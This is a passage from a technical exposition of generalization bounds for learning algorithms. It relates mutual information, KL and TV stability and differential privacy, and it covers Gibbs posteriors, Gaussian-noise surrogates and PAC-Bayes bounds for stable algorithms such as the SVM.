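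If I(W;S) ≤ εn, the Xu–Raginsky bound on the expected gap is √(2R²ε). If ε is instead the privacy parameter of a differentially private algorithm, then I(W;S) ≤ ε²n/2, and for a loss in [0,1] the expected gap is at most ε/2. With a privacy parameter of 0.1 and n = 1,000, the mutual information is at most 5 nats and the expected gap at most 0.05. Neither bound on the gap depends on n, so they shrink with more data only if ε does.

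Averaging makes the bound much tighter for the noisy bit. With n = 1,000, its KL constant gives I(W;S) ≤ 1,760 nats, whereas its leave-one-out constant gives a bound of 0.37 nats, which is the true value of I(W;S).

TV stability is not part of this chain because it does not bound I(W;S). Consider an algorithm that publishes Z_1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns a fixed hypothesis. It is TV stable with constant 0.01, but if the examples are continuous, I(W;S) is infinite. The same algorithm is (0, 0.01)-differentially private, so approximate differential privacy does not bound I(W;S) either. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that TV stability with constant ε does imply that CMI is at most εn.

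### Information about a single example

The argument in step 4 also works with no other examples in the conditioning, which gives I(W;Z_i) ≤ I(W;Z_i|Z_1, ..., Z_{i−1}). For independent examples, therefore,

Σ_i I(W;Z_i) ≤ I(W;S) ≤ Σ_i I(W;Z_i|Z_{−i}).

The three quantities can be very different. Suppose the examples are independent fair bits and W is their parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Each bit is independent of the parity, so the left side is zero. The parity is one fair bit computed from the sample, so I(W;S) = log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Given all the other bits, the parity determines the remaining one, so each term on the right is log 2. For n = 1,000, the right side is about 693 nats.

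Only the right side measures the effect of replacing one example. I(W;Z_i|Z_{−i}) holds the other n − 1 examples fixed and measures how the output's distribution changes as Z_i varies, which is the comparison used to define stability. I(W;S) compares the output's distribution for one sample with its average over entirely new samples. I(W;Z_i) averages over the other examples first, which can hide a strong dependence on Z_i, as it does for the parity.

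For bounding the average gap, this averaging is an advantage. The expected training loss depends only on the pairs (W, Z_i), one at a time, and the expected population loss is what we would get if W and Z_i were independent. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, apply the Donsker–Varadhan argument to each pair and get

|E[F(W) − F_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2R² I(W;Z_i)).

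This bound is never worse than the bound with I(W;S), by the left inequality above and the concavity of the square root. In the parity example, it gives an expected gap of zero for any loss. Like the block bound of Frey and colleagues, it can also be finite for a deterministic algorithm.

The drawback is that I(W;Z_i) can be small for each of several analyses of the same data but large for their combined output. Suppose one analysis publishes the parity of all the bits and another publishes the parity of all but the first bit. Neither output carries any information about any single bit, but together they reveal Z_1 exactly.

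Feldman and Steinke prove that the constants of leave-one-out KL stability and mutual information stability add up over successive analyses, even if each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. Their definition of mutual information stability covers dependent examples because the examples are generally no longer independent once we condition on the first output.

"Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis" uses this result to analyse an algorithm that answers k questions, each about the mean of a function with values in [0,1]. Each question may depend on earlier answers. The algorithm returns the sample mean plus Gaussian noise scaled to the function's standard deviation on the sample. With n examples, each answer is as accurate, up to a logarithmic factor, as if it came from n/√k fresh examples. For 100 questions and 10,000 examples, that is 1,000 examples per question,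 ignoring the logarithmic factor, compared with 100 if the analyst uses a separate part of the data for each question. Earlier analyses of added noise relied on differential privacy, which requires noise scaled to the function's whole range, so they gave weaker accuracy guarantees for functions with small variance.

### Back to loss stability

KL stability also implies a version of loss stability, with the loss averaged over the algorithm's own randomness. If KL(Q_S‖Q_{S'}) ≤ ε, then for any set E the data processing inequality gives kl(Q_S(E)‖Q_{S'}(E)) ≤ ε, and by Pinsker's inequality the two probabilities differ by at most √(ε/2). The algorithm is therefore TV stable with constant √(ε/2). The expected value of a loss in [0,1] is the average, over thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Each of these probabilities changes by at most √(ε/2), so for every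 point z

|E ℓ(A(S), z) − E ℓ(A(S'), z)| ≤ √(ε/2).

The replace-one identity bounds the expected gap by √(ε/2). The mutual information bound was √(2R²ε), which is the same when R = 1/2. So for a KL-stable algorithm with a bounded loss, using mutual information doesn't improve the bound on the expected gap. It helps when only the averaged definitions hold, as with the noisy bit, and when the loss is unbounded but sub-Gaussian.

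Differential privacy also leads to high-probability guarantees. Bassily and colleagues consider an (ε, εβ)-differentially private algorithm whose answers match the sample to within ε, except with probability εβ. They show that its answers match the population to within a constant times ε, except with probability of order β. Their guarantees for KL and TV stability are weaker.

### The Gibbs posterior

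Many algorithms need added noise before these definitions apply with useful constants, but the Gibbs posterior from the previous section, with density proportional to p(w) exp(−τF_S(w)), is already random. Hellström and colleagues call τ the *inverse temperature*. As τ approaches zero, the algorithm samples from the prior, and as τ grows without limit, it minimizes the training loss.

Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, show that this algorithm is differentially private. For a loss in [0,1], replacing one example changes F_S(w) by at most 1/n, so the factor exp(−τF_S(w)) changes by a ratio of at most e^(τ/n). The normalizing constant is the average of that factor under the prior, so it changes by at most the same ratio. The density therefore changes by a ratio of at most e^(2τ/n), and the algorithm is (2τ/n)-differentially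 private. The chain above then gives

I(W;S) ≤ 2τ²/n and an expected gap of at most τ/n.

With n = 1,000 and τ = 100, the privacy parameter is 0.2, the mutual information is at most 20 nats, and the expected gap is at most 0.1. The method of Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor from the previous section limits the KL divergence to 19 nats and the gap to 0.12, both with 95% confidence.

The leave-one-out definition improves the average bound. Let M_i be the Gibbs posterior with the loss on Z_i left out of the sum. Then log(q_S(w)/m_i(w)) equals −(τ/n) ℓ(w, Z_i) plus a constant, so it varies over an interval of length τ/n, compared with 4τ/n in the privacy argument. The calculation in step 1 gives KL(Q_S‖M_i) ≤ τ²/(8n²), so I(W;S) ≤ τ²/(8n), which is 1.25 nats in the example. The expected gap is then at most τ/(4n), or 0.025.

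This last bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose the prior labels every point of a very large domain by independent fair coin flips, and the loss is the 0-1 loss. The Gibbs posterior then errs on each training example with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.475 and on a fresh point with probability 0.5, so the gap is about 0.025. Hellström and colleagues also mention an exact formula, in which the expected gap equals 1/τ times the sum of I(W;S) and the same divergence with its two distributions swapped. In this example, each divergence is about 1.25 nats and τ = 100, so the formula also gives a gap of about 2.5/100 = 0.025.

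The gap vanishes with more data only if τ grows more slowly than n. According to Hellström and colleagues, PAC-Bayes bounds typically use a τ proportional to n. When τ = n, the best of the bounds above is 0.25 at every sample size.

### The Bayesian Stability Zoo

The definitions so far mostly compare the output distributions for two neighbouring samples. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, study definitions that compare the output distribution with a prior P, so the KL term of a PAC-Bayes bound can itself define stability. They call a learning algorithm KL-stable if, with probability approaching 1 over samples, KL(Q_S‖P) is at most f(n) for some function f that grows more slowly than n. Since f(n)/n tends to zero, so does the square-root term in the PAC-Bayes bound.

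Moran and colleagues divide these definitions into a distribution-independent family, in which one prior must work for every data distribution, and a distribution-dependent family, in which each data distribution may have its own prior, such as the oracle prior P_W. Mutual information belongs to the second family because I(W;S) is the expected KL divergence from P_W. They use "mutual information stability" to mean that I(W;S) grows more slowly than n, which is closer to the conclusion of the chain above than to Feldman and Steinke's per-example definition.

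| | Distribution-independent | Distribution-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent notions | Pure differential privacy; KL stability; stability in Rényi divergence of any order from 1 to infinity | Approximate differential privacy; KL stability; mutual information stability; global stability |
| Also equivalent if the domain is countable | | TV stability; replicability |
| Classes with a stable learner | Finite fractional clique dimension | Finite Littlestone dimension |

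Rényi divergences include KL divergence (order 1) and the maximum log ratio (order infinity). Global stability requires the algorithm to output some single hypothesis with at least a fixed probability. A replicable algorithm usually returns the same hypothesis on two independent samples if both runs use the same random coin flips. Moran and colleagues proved most of the equivalences in the first column, and their second column summarizes work by several groups.

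The *Littlestone dimension* comes from online learning, where a learner predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner while keeping all the labels consistent with some classifier in the class. If this dimension is infinite, as it is for thresholds on the real line, no learner for the class satisfies any of the notions in the table.

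Two definitions are equivalent here if every class of classifiers that has a learner satisfying one also has a learner satisfying the other. A learner must drive its population loss to zero whenever some classifier in the class is perfect. The two learners can differ, so a single algorithm may satisfy only one of two equivalent definitions. For example, the algorithm that publishes Z_1 with a small probability is approximately differentially private, but its output has infinite mutual information with its sample, although the table lists the two notions as equivalent.

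The proof for the distribution-independent family contains another example. If a class has finite fractional clique dimension, there is a prior under which a random hypothesis fits any n consistent examples perfectly with probability at least 1/q(n), for some polynomial q. The learner draws hypotheses from this prior until one fits. Its output distribution is the prior conditioned on an event of probability at least 1/q(n), so the density ratio is at most q(n) and the KL divergence is at most log q(n). With q(n) = n² and n = 1,000, this bound is 13.8 nats. But this learner is not differentially private for any ε, since replacing one example can rule out a previously possible hypothesis. The theorem guarantees only that some other learner for the class is private.

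The definitions are also too coarse to determine the size of a bound. An algorithm with a KL divergence of 10 nats at every sample size counts as stable, and so does one with a divergence of 10√n nats. At n = 1,000, ignoring the confidence term, the square-root PAC-Bayes bound on the gap is 0.07 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

Converting one kind of stable learner into another can also take many more examples or much more computation. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit conversions between approximate differential privacy, replicability and two related notions, for a broad range of statistical problems with finitely many possible outputs. Making a private algorithm replicable can require nearly the square of the original sample size, so a method that needs 1,000 examples might need about a million after conversion. The paper also constructs problems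 that are easy to solve privately but that no efficient algorithm can solve replicably without breaking public-key cryptography.

One result in the Zoo does improve a given algorithm. It starts from a learner that performs slightly better than random guessing on samples of some fixed size and has bounded expected KL divergence from a single prior. Moran and colleagues run this learner repeatedly on small subsamples and take a majority vote. The resulting learner's KL divergence grows only like log n, and its expected loss shrinks like √(log n / n).

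### A measure based on L_p norms

The 2026 paper by Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues replaces mutual information with a family of measures that Mojahedian and colleagues had introduced in 2019. For α ≥ 1,

V_α(S;W) = E_W [(E_S |q_S(W)/p_W(W) − 1|^α)^(1/α)],

where W has density p_W, its average over samples, and S is an independent sample. V_α is zero when the output does not depend on the sample, and a larger α gives more weight to large density ratios.

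At α = 1, the measure V_1 is twice the expected TV distance between Q_S and P_W, which is the distance used in the Zoo's distribution-dependent TV stability with P_W as the prior. By Pinsker's inequality, V_1 is at most √(2 I(W;S)). The resulting bound on the gap is weak because it multiplies V_1 by the largest possible difference between training and population loss, which need not shrink with n. At α = 2, the measure V_2 is the integral over w of the standard deviation of q_S(w) across samples, and for sub-Gaussian losses the expected gap is at most (R/√n) V_2. Values of α above 2 allow losses with infinite variance, but the rate slows to n^(−1/α). No value of α reproduces the mutual information bound.

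To control V_2, Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues return to comparing neighbouring samples. Their condition, *adaptive density stability*, requires |q_S(w) − q_{S'}(w)| ≤ γ p_W(w) for every w. It implies TV stability with constant γ/2 and an expected gap of at most Rγ/√2. Like differential privacy, it must hold at every hypothesis, but it measures the change relative to the average density p_W.

For the Gibbs posterior with a loss in [0,1], the paper obtains γ = e^(2τ)(e^(2τ/n) − 1). With n = 1,000 and τ = 1, this limits the gap to 0.0052, whereas the privacy argument gives 0.001. The factor e^(2τ) appears because the proof relates q_S to p_W by changing all n examples one at a time. At τ = 100 that factor is about 10^87, and the paper warns that the constant grows rapidly with the inverse temperature.

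## Why Gaussian noise turns distance into information

The Gibbs posterior is random by design, but many algorithms return a single hypothesis for each sample, and the distributional definitions give them no useful constant. For example, an algorithm that returns the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 has argument stability β = 0.001, because replacing one number moves the average by at most 0.001. If a replacement moves the average from 0.500 to 0.501, the two output distributions are point masses at different points, so the TV distance between them is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. Both values would be the same if the outputs were 0.4 apart or a billionth apart. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of hypotheses, and it doesn't depend on how close two different hypotheses are. This is why a very stable algorithm can still have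 infinite mutual information with its sample, as the first section noted.

Adding continuous noise solves the problem. If we blur each output over a region of width σ, two outputs much closer together than σ become hard to tell apart, and the KL divergence between the blurred versions measures their distance in units of σ. Rerunning training with several random seeds is not enough. Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* that this produces a finite set of outputs for each sample, and different samples produce different sets.

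### The Gaussian identity

Let a and b be two points in d-dimensional space. Let ξ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, independent across coordinates, and write N(a, σ²I) for the distribution of a + ξ. Its density at x is a constant times exp(−‖x − a‖²/(2σ²)), and the constant does not depend on a. The log ratio of the densities centred at a and b is therefore

[‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²]/(2σ²).

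At x = a + ξ this equals ‖a − b‖²/(2σ²) + ⟨a − b, ξ⟩/σ². The second term averages to zero, which leaves

KL(N(a, σ²I)‖N(b, σ²I)) = ‖a − b‖²/(2σ²).

With σ = 0.01, the divergence between the noisy versions of 0.500 and 0.501 is 0.005 nats. For 0.500 and 0.900 it is 800 nats. The dimension d does not appear in the formula because only the noise along the line from a to b helps hide the difference between them.

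Altschuler and Chewi (2023) recall in *Shifted Composition I* that the Rényi divergence of order q between the same two Gaussians is q times their KL divergence. It grows without limit as q does, so Gaussian noise never makes an algorithm purely differentially private, however large σ is. This is because the log ratio in the derivation above contains ⟨a − b, ξ⟩, which has no upper limit.

### From points to distributions

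The identity covers outputs that are fixed points before the noise. Some algorithms are already random, for instance because they process the examples in random order, and for these we need to compare two noisy distributions. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the following lemma. If X and Y are random vectors with finite second moments and the noise ξ is independent of both, then

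KL(P_{X+ξ}‖P_{Y+ξ}) ≤ E‖X − Y‖²/(2σ²),

where P_{X+ξ} is the distribution of X + ξ.

To prove it, draw X and Y as a pair and then add the noise. Given the pair (x, y), the two noisy vectors have distributions N(x, σ²I) and N(y, σ²I), whose KL divergence is ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). The average of this divergence over pairs is the KL divergence between the two joint distributions of the pair and the noisy vector. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the distributions of the noisy vectors alone is no larger.

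The lemma holds for every way of pairing X with Y, so we can choose the pairing with the smallest average squared distance. That minimum is the squared *Wasserstein-2 distance* W₂², which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The KL divergence is then at most W₂²/(2σ²).

The bound depends heavily on how we pair X and Y. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal chance, Y is 0.001 or 1.001 with equal chance, and σ = 0.01. If we pair each value of X with the nearer value of Y, the bound is 0.005 nats. If we draw X and Y independently, the average squared distance is about 0.5 and the bound is about 2,500 nats.

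Neu and colleagues credit Tor Lattimore with suggesting this version of the lemma, which repaired an error a referee had found in their main proof. They note that Raginsky and Sason had published essentially the same result in 2013. Altschuler and Chewi prove more generally that any random transformation that satisfies such a bound for fixed starting points also satisfies it for random ones. They call the results *reverse transport inequalities*, because ordinary transport inequalities bound a Wasserstein distance by a KL divergence.

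### From argument stability to a bound on the gap

Let A be a deterministic algorithm with argument stability β, and let the loss be L-Lipschitz in the hypothesis and sub-Gaussian with parameter R. The *Gaussian surrogate* of A returns Ã = A(S) + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise independent of the sample S. We use the surrogate only to prove a bound for A, in five steps.

1. *Bound the information by a variance.* Given the sample, the surrogate's output has distribution N(A(S), σ²I). Take N(E A(S), σ²I) as the prior, which depends on the data distribution but not on the sample. The mutual information is at most the expected KL divergence from any prior, so the Gaussian identity gives I(Ã;S) ≤ E‖A(S) − E A(S)‖²/(2σ²).
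2. *Bound the variance by the stability.* The Efron–Stein inequality gives E‖A(S) − E A(S)‖² ≤ ½ Σ_i E‖A(S) − A(S^i)‖², where S^i is the sample with example i replaced by a fresh one. Each term in the sum is at most β², so the variance is at most nβ²/2 and I(Ã;S) ≤ nβ²/(4σ²).
3. *Bound the surrogate's gap.* The Xu–Raginsky bound √(2R² I(Ã;S)/n) becomes Rβ/(σ√2). The sample size cancels, so it matters only through β.
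4. *Return to the original algorithm.* The gap of A equals the gap of Ã plus [F(A(S)) − F(Ã)] plus [F_S(Ã) − F_S(A(S))]. These last two *residual terms* are the changes in population and training loss that the noise causes. Each is at most L‖ξ‖, and E‖ξ‖ ≤ √(E‖ξ‖²) = σ√d, so together they add at most 2Lσ√d on average.
5. *Choose σ.* The sum Rβ/(σ√2) + 2Lσ√d is smallest when its two terms are equal, at σ² = Rβ/(2√2 L√d). The expected gap of A is then at most 2√(√2 RLβ√d).

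Take L = 1, R = 1/2, d = 100 and β = 0.001. The best σ is about 0.0042 and the bound is about 0.168. Loss stability gives Lβ = 0.001 for the same algorithm, with no noise at all. Other values of σ do worse:

| σ | Surrogate's gap, at most | Residual terms, at most | Bound for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.354 | 0.020 | 0.374 |
| 0.0042 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.168 |
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.400 | 0.418 |

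Stability enters in step 2, where the Efron–Stein inequality gives a much stronger bound than the triangle inequality. Two unrelated samples differ in all n examples, so the triangle inequality allows their outputs to be nβ apart. Using that distance in step 1 would make the bound on the surrogate's gap √(2n) times larger, or about 45 times for n = 1,000. Efron–Stein does better because the effects of independent examples partly cancel. If we reveal the examples one at a time and track the conditional expectation of A(S), its n successive changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squared lengths add up to the variance. The i-th change has expected squared length at most ½ E‖A(S) − A(S^i)‖², because half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is its variance.

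The first two steps use only an average of squared movements, so β can be the root-mean-square movement instead of the largest possible one. Neu and colleagues state a bound of this type for any algorithm with vector outputs. They compare the outputs W and W' on two independent samples, and their information term leads to √(R² E‖W − W'‖²/(nσ²)). This is √2 times the bound from steps 1 and 3, because E‖W − W'‖² is twice the variance of W. The term contains no Lipschitz constant or parameter count, but the residual terms depend on d.

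In step 4 the noise can push a hypothesis outside the allowed set. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) therefore projects the noisy output back onto that set. Projection does not increase the information, by the data processing inequality, and projection onto a convex set does not move the output further from A(S), so the five steps still work.

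Rammal and colleagues published a close variant of the whole conversion. They measure information by how well the output reveals which one of n examples was left out of training. For a loss in [0,1], their bound on the surrogate's gap is about β/(2σ), and their residual is also 2Lσ√d. Optimizing over σ gives a bound of about 2√(Lβ√d), which is 0.2 in the example above.

### Why the result is so much weaker than stability

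The conversion replaces Lβ with a multiple of √(RLβ) d^(1/4), so it loses a square root and a factor that grows with the dimension.

The square root comes from the trade-off in step 5. Raising σ shrinks the bound on the surrogate's gap and raises the residual in the same proportion, so the product of the two terms is √2 RLβ√d at every σ. Their sum is at least twice the square root of that product, which is proportional to √β. If β falls by a factor of 100, the stability bound does too, but the converted bound falls only by a factor of 10. In the example, a converted bound of 0.01 would require β to be about 0.0000035, while the stability bound reaches 0.01 at β = 0.01.

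The bound depends on the dimension because the noise has to hide a movement whose direction we do not know in advance. The noise must therefore cover every direction, which gives it a typical length of σ√d. In the example this is 0.042, or 42 times the movement β. With a million weights instead of 100, the bound would be 1.68, which is useless for a loss in [0,1].

The surrogate is as stable as the original algorithm. If we run it on two neighbouring samples with the same noise ξ, the outputs are still at most β apart, so the replace-one identity bounds its expected gap by Lβ = 0.001 for every σ. Step 3 gives 0.084 because it does not use the Lipschitz constant, so its bound has to hold even for a loss that jumps between two points a tiny distance apart. That bound is smaller than Lβ only when σ > R/(L√2), which is 0.35 in the example, and at that noise level the bound on the residual terms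 is about 7.

Step 3 doesn't need mutual information either. On two neighbouring samples, the surrogate's output distributions are Gaussians with centres at most β apart, so the surrogate is KL-stable with constant β²/(2σ²). For a loss in [0,1], the previous section's Pinsker bound then limits the expected gap to β/(2σ). Step 3 with R = 1/2 gives β/(2√2 σ), which is smaller by only a factor of √2. At σ = 0.0042 the two bounds are 0.119 and 0.084, and the exact TV distance between the two Gaussians gives about 0.095. The first two are proportional to β/σ, and the third is approximately so when β/σ is small.

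Averaging any loss in [0,1] over Gaussian noise makes it Lipschitz in the centre of the noise, with a constant of at most about 0.4/σ. As the first section showed, a deterministic classifier has no useful loss stability under the 0-1 loss, but the noise-averaged surrogate does. With β = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, the surrogate's expected gap is at most 0.035, with no Lipschitz assumption on the original loss. This guarantee covers only the noisy classifier, and extending it to the original one would require showing that the noise rarely changes a predicted label.

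Another use is to replace information quantities that cannot be computed in practice. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the information terms in PAC-Bayes and related bounds as essentially intractable for the standard methods of training deep networks, and presents stability constants as a way to remove them. The five steps are a simple example, since they replace I(Ã;S) with nβ²/(4σ²). Stability alone already gives a better bound on the average gap of a stable algorithm with a Lipschitz loss, so the five steps are more useful as a link between theories.

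### Smooth and flat losses

The residual bound 2Lσ√d assumes that the noise always changes the loss in the worst direction. A loss is *μ-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most μ‖u‖ when the hypothesis moves by u. For such a loss, Neu and colleagues show that the linear part of the change averages to zero, because the noise is symmetric, and that the rest averages at most μσ²d/2. The two residual terms together therefore add at most μσ²d, which is quadratic in σ, whereas the Lipschitz bound is linear.

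A smaller residual allows more noise. Minimizing Rβ/(σ√2) + μσ²d gives a bound proportional to β^(2/3)(μd)^(1/3). In the example with μ = 1, the best σ rises from 0.0042 to 0.012 and the bound falls from 0.168 to 0.044, which is still 44 times the stability bound.

The constant μ is the largest curvature in any direction, but the residual depends on the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If the loss is close to quadratic near A(S), with second-derivative matrix H, each residual term is about σ²/2 times the trace of H. Suppose 5 of the 100 directions have curvature 1 and the other 95 have curvature 0.001. The trace is then about 5.1 instead of 100, and the bound falls to about 0.016. Flat minima help in this sense, but Neu and colleagues say that their results give "minimal credence" to the popular idea that wide minima generalize well.

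Flatness alone cannot explain generalization, because one can rescale the weights of a network so that its predictions stay the same but its curvature becomes arbitrarily large. Rammal and colleagues repeat this well-known objection, and their own bound combines the curvature with the distances between the weights learned from different subsets of the data. These distances also change under the rescaling.

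The residual terms can also cancel. They enter the exact decomposition in step 4 with opposite signs, so they sum to zero if the noise raises the training loss and the population loss by the same amount. Neu and colleagues keep the signs for this reason. Haghifam and colleagues take absolute values and explain that the signed decomposition can be trivial. For example, a surrogate that always outputs the zero vector has no information about the sample and no gap, so the signed residual terms add up to exactly the gap of the original algorithm, and the decomposition only restates that gap. The same happens with Gaussian noise as σ grows without limit. The cancellation is therefore useful only if we have separate evidence that noise affects the two losses in similar ways.

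*Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (Lugosi and Neu, 2022) uses noise only to define a distance between distributions, the KL divergence after Gaussian smoothing, which stays finite even when the original distributions share no points. It assumes a very smooth loss, whose derivatives of every order share a common bound. The smoothed distance then directly controls differences in the expected loss, so no separate residual terms appear. With σ = 1/(2√d), which does not shrink as n grows, the bound is of order √(d E W₂²/n), where W₂ is the distance between the output's distribution given the sample and that distribution's average over samples.

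For a deterministic algorithm with argument stability β, the Efron–Stein inequality limits E W₂² to nβ², so Lugosi and Neu's bound becomes proportional to β√d. The bound now scales with β instead of √β, but its dimension factor is √d instead of d^(1/4). It also requires the loss to have infinitely many derivatives, which excludes the hinge loss and every other loss with a corner. Lugosi and Neu conjecture that a more careful analysis could remove this requirement and improve the dependence on d.

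### Why Gaussian noise and not some other kind

Any noise with a density would blur a point mass, but uniform noise on an interval fails for KL divergence. The slightest shift gives some outputs positive probability under one distribution and zero under the other, so the divergence is infinite even when the TV distance is small. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, and every shift of it has a finite divergence. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) observes that KL divergence after Gaussian smoothing is also always finite when the underlying distribution is sub-Gaussian.

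The divergence also has to be quadratic in the distance for step 3 to work as well as it does. The bounds on the gap take a square root of the information, which turns β² back into β. If the divergence grew in proportion to β, the surrogate's gap would be of order √β even without the residual terms.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/b). The KL divergence between this noise and a shifted copy is quadratic for small shifts and linear for large ones. The log ratio of the two densities is bounded, so Laplace noise provides pure differential privacy, which Gaussian noise cannot. But for a small shift, its KL divergence is twice that of Gaussian noise with the same variance. For any noise with a smooth density and variance σ², the divergence under a small shift t is about t²J/2, where J is the Fisher information of the noise. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, J is at least 1/σ²,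 with equality only for Gaussian noise, so Gaussian noise has the smallest divergence under a small shift for a given variance.

The Gaussian formula is also exact and depends only on the distance. Most of the calculations in this section would be much messier with product Laplace noise, whose divergence depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length.

Finally, Gaussian noise is easy to divide into parts. A sum of independent Gaussian vectors is Gaussian and their variances add, so we can treat noise of variance σ² as the sum of many smaller noise terms. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two sequences of random steps is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, and with Gaussian noise each of these has a closed form. Neu and colleagues use both facts to spread the noise over the steps of a training run, which a later section describes. They trace the idea of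 adding noise for analysis to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Langford and Caruana in 2002, before mutual information bounds existed.

### Dimension, direction and the choice of σ

Noise of equal size in every direction is simple but wasteful. With a general covariance matrix Σ, the Gaussian identity becomes

KL(N(a, Σ)‖N(b, Σ)) = ½ (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b),

and the two residual terms add at most 2L√tr(Σ), where tr(Σ) is the total variance. Suppose the loss depends on only 4 of the 100 coordinates. We can then add enormous noise to the other 96 at no cost in loss, and the output reveals almost nothing through them. Only the 4 remaining coordinates count towards the dimension, and the bound in the main example falls from 0.168 to 0.075.

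Rammal and colleagues take the best noise covariance to be the inverse of H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, so that the noise is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep. The bound can still be too loose to be useful in high dimensions. They retrained the image classifier ResNet-18 on two standard datasets, leaving out one example at a time, and added noise with σ = 0.1. Its test errors were 0.339 and 0.134, and its training errors were zero. Adding noise to the weights gave bounds of 9.65 and 8.51, although the error cannot exceed 1. Adding noise to the network's predictions gave bounds of about 0.5, and a later section returns to that method. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) had already added noise to predictions.

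Steps 1 to 4 hold for every fixed noise level σ, so we can use the best one without a correction for trying several. Haghifam and colleagues point out that σ may even depend on the unknown data distribution, since the surrogate exists only in the proof. However, σ may not depend on the sample, because the identity requires both Gaussians to have the same covariance and the prior's covariance cannot depend on the sample.

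If the variances differ by a ratio r, the KL divergence increases by (d/2)(r − 1 − log r), even when the means agree, so a small mismatch can add a lot in high dimension. With d = 100 and a variance 10% too large, the increase is 0.23 nats, compared with 0.028 from the shift between neighbouring samples in the main example. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) identifies fixed covariances as a limitation of earlier work. It lets the covariance depend on the history of the training run and accounts separately for the penalty when the actual and reference covariances differ.

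Another option is to actually run the surrogate, as Xu and Raginsky propose when they use random noise to regularize training-loss minimization. The guarantee then applies to the noisy algorithm, so it has no residual terms, but the noise raises the training loss, and the user has to choose σ in advance.

Neither extreme of σ gives a useful bound for the original algorithm. Without noise (σ = 0), the information may be infinite. As σ grows, the information falls as 1/σ², but the output moves so far from A(S) that the residual terms no longer shrink with more data. Haghifam and colleagues prove that for some convex learning problems no value in between gives a useful bound either, although stability gives a good one for the same algorithm.

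## PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms

When the Gaussian surrogate itself is used for prediction, a PAC-Bayes bound gives a guarantee for the observed sample with no residual terms. The best centre for a Gaussian prior is the algorithm's average output. Nobody can compute this average, but stability limits how far the actual output can be from it.

### A Gaussian prior at the expected output

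*PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to algorithms whose hypotheses are vectors in a Hilbert space, possibly infinite-dimensional. After training, the user draws a fresh hypothesis from the posterior Q = N(A(S), σ²I) for each prediction. The prior P = N(E A(S), σ²I) is the one from step 1 of the last section's conversion. Let D = ‖A(S) − E A(S)‖, and let A have argument stability β.

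1. By the Gaussian identity, KL(Q‖P) = D²/(2σ²).
2. The mean of D is at most β√n. As in the argument behind the Efron–Stein inequality, A(S) − E A(S) is a sum of n uncorrelated changes. Each has length at most β, so E D² ≤ nβ².
3. D is rarely far above its mean. Replacing one example moves A(S) by at most β and leaves E A(S) where it was, so D changes by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality covers functions of n independent inputs that change by a bounded amount when one input changes. It implies that D exceeds its mean by more than β√(n log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ.
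4. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, D ≤ √n β (1 + √(½ log(1/δ))). Substituting this into the Langford–Seeger bound uses up another δ of failure probability.

The result holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the sample:

kl(E_Q F_S(W)‖E_Q F(W)) ≤ [(nβ²/(2σ²)) (1 + √(½ log(1/δ)))² + log((n + 1)/δ)]/n.

The expected output E A(S) does not appear on the right-hand side. McDiarmid's inequality applies only to real-valued functions, so step 3 applies it to the distance D rather than to the vector A(S). The Efron–Stein inequality would improve the constant slightly. It gives E D² ≤ nβ²/2, which replaces the 1 in the first bracket with 0.71 and lowers the bound on the KL divergence by a quarter at δ = 0.05.

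Pinsker's inequality makes the rate easier to read. The gap of the noisy predictor is at most

(β/(2σ)) (1 + √(½ log(1/δ))) + √(log((n + 1)/δ)/(2n)).

The sample size cancels from the stability term, as it did in the average bound of the last section. The confidence requirement multiplies that term by only √log(1/δ).

### The support vector machine

A *support vector machine* (SVM) classifies an input x by the sign of the score ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where φ maps inputs to vectors of length at most 1. It minimizes (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, φ(x)⟩), where the label y is +1 or −1. The stability result of Bousquet and Elisseeff gives β ≤ 2/(λn), so the theorem becomes

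kl(E_Q F_S(W)‖E_Q F(W)) ≤ (2/(σ²λ²n²)) (1 + √(½ log(1/δ)))² + log((n + 1)/δ)/n.

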